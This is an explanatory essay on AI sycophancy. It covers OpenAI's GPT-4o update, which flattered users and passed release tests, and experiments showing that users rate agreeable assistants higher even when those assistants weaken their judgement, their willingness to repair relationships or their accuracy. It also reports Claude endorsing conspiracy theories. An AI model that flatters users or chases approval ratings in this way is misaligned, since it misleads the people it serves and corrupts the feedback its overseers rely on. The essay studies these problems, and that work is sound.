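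OpenAI tested the update before release. Results were generally good on its offline tests, which cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In a trial with a small number of users, ratings and usage figures suggested that people liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

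OpenAI released the update despite a vague warning from a few experts, because the test results were favourable and users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised there to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good. It also promised to take expert testers' impressions more seriously and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

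OpenAI is explaining its own mistake here, in what it calls an "early assessment", and outsiders can't check the explanation against the ratings or the training runs. OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't report training a copy of the model without the thumbs signal, so its accounts don't show how much that signal contributed. The accounts are stronger evidence about the tests, because OpenAI had little reason to invent favourable results and then say it had acted on them despite a warning.

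### Which condition the ratings failed

The users' ratings may have been sincere and consistent. Suppose a user describes a plan to leave her job, gets a reply full of praise and gives it a thumbs-up. She has recorded her reaction correctly and might react the same way next week. But she doesn't know how the plan will turn out, and because she sees only one reply, she can't tell that the assistant would have praised almost any plan. If knowing either fact would change her rating, the rating is unreliable because she lacked information.

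Some users may enjoy praise even when they know it is empty. Their ratings would reliably measure how pleasant an answer is, but they wouldn't be a valid measure of whether it helped. A filter that dropped inconsistent raters, or one that dropped raters who disagreed with the majority, would keep both ratings of pleasantness and ratings of helpfulness. Among the people whose opinions OpenAI describes, the majority filter would have removed the expert testers.

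OpenAI's accounts contain no individual ratings, so they can't show how many users fell into each group. Several experiments have since compared what people think of agreeable assistants with how those assistants affect them.

### Support in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a supportive or a critical AI about a real conflict from their own lives.

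These are the estimated effects of the supportive AI, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
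| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the AI that made them less willing to apologise or change. The effect also appeared in their messages to the other person in the dispute, where 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. In the second experiment, participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more, but its effect on their judgement of the dispute was not detectably different.

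A developer wouldn't have spotted the problem from participants' comments either. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, people described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

According to the preprint, the critical AI in the third experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compared automatic approval with automatic condemnation, and people might reasonably rate condemnation lower. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as support. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts participants discussed, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined disputes did have a verdict for comparison, but it came from Reddit users,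 who are themselves a kind of rater.

### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which gave several perspectives without taking a side. Each reply went through the model a second time to remove any remaining validating language. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the neutral AI or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, those who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral AI. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic, although the two studies asked different questions.

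Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. One group had no AI, and the others held 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who talked to the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who talked to the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks.

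But the sycophantic group became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If satisfaction is roughly normally distributed, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. They found no difference between the groups in time spent with others or in intellectual humility.

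This result raises a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People still rated the sycophantic AI higher after three weeks, so a developer who only waited longer before asking users about the assistant could still reward flattery. The possible harm appeared only when the researchers asked about users' relationships with other people.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only the choices would miss this distinction, and training on the majority's choice would also ignore the 45.4% who preferred a less flattering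 assistant.

### When more flattery wins no more approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tests whether users give the most agreeable assistant the best ratings, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people wrote emails and revised them using the AI's feedback.

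The table gives each version's accuracy on a separate test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The ratings, from the policy discussions, are differences from the accurate version on a five-point scale. The last column shows how much the emails improved, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
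| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People rated the accurate version lowest, even though their final emails were about as good with it as with the others. Their ratings also did not distinguish the ordinary model from the strongly sycophantic one, which gave in to almost every wrong argument. However, the policy questions had no correct answers, so participants had little chance to catch the model giving in. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked only the tone.

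More specific questions may reveal differences that overall ratings miss. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, to solve a technical problem. They largely failed to notice the sycophancy, and five of the 24 noticed slight differences but attributed them to features such as formatting or tone. Participants still rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much they felt they had improved at the task.

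*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that users' approval can be a good guide. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money and sharing it with someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without AI. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

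Despite this, talking to the ordinary AI brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% had predicted the reverse. Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, but on tasks with correct answers the AI also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version moved people less, and they rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

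The subject may explain the difference, since an AI can contribute many facts to an investment decision, while a quarrel involves the user's opinion of herself. The amount of agreement may also matter. Naveed and Fain found that making an ordinary model more sycophantic did not make people like it more, as did Conlon and Schwardmann. Users' ratings might therefore discourage developers from making an assistant less agreeable, but not reward them for making it ever more flattering. The GPT-4o trial is a possible exception, because users seemed to like a version more sycophantic than the one it replaced, though they may have liked its other changes.

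### Ratings from real conversations

In these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and wrote the AI's instructions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead studied conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that might lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

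The researchers also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI described the same pattern, and this data came from a different company. The result is only a correlation. People who choose to leave ratings may differ from other users, and the classifiers make mistakes. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

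Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that had learned to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers through Anthropic-style training, which is meant to make such models safer. The model still sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so asking for those qualities in the training data was not enough to remove the problem.

Developers might be able to correct some of these ratings by asking users again later. In some of the conversations, users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude came back regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users would probably lower their ratings if asked. But most of those who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed still believed them, so they would probably give the same rating again.

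### Raters and written principles

OpenAI's accounts say more about how it uses ratings than about the people who supply them. They describe the expert testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly and also use their own judgement and taste. In Coyne's terms, these testers extend the designers' judgement, while ordinary users supply evidence about what users like. The accounts don't say how many testers there were, how OpenAI checked their judgement, whether it filtered the thumbs ratings, or how it selects or trains the people who write example answers.

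Written principles can reduce developers' reliance on general preferences. Sharma and colleagues write that developers now often train on artificial data generated from such principles, though human feedback remains central. But the GPT-4o episode shows that having a principle isn't enough, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. OpenAI acknowledged that stated goals need to be backed by strong tests.

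Such a test also depends on someone's judgement. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether AI replies endorsed a user's actions and compared its labels with people's. The labels were reliable when a reply explicitly approved or disapproved, but not when the labeller had to distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. The researchers therefore left implicit and neutral replies out of their main measure. For general requests for advice, this left a median of 885 of the 3,027 replies per model. A developer who used the same measure to enforce a rule against flattery would catch open praise but miss an assistant that helped with a bad plan without commenting on it.
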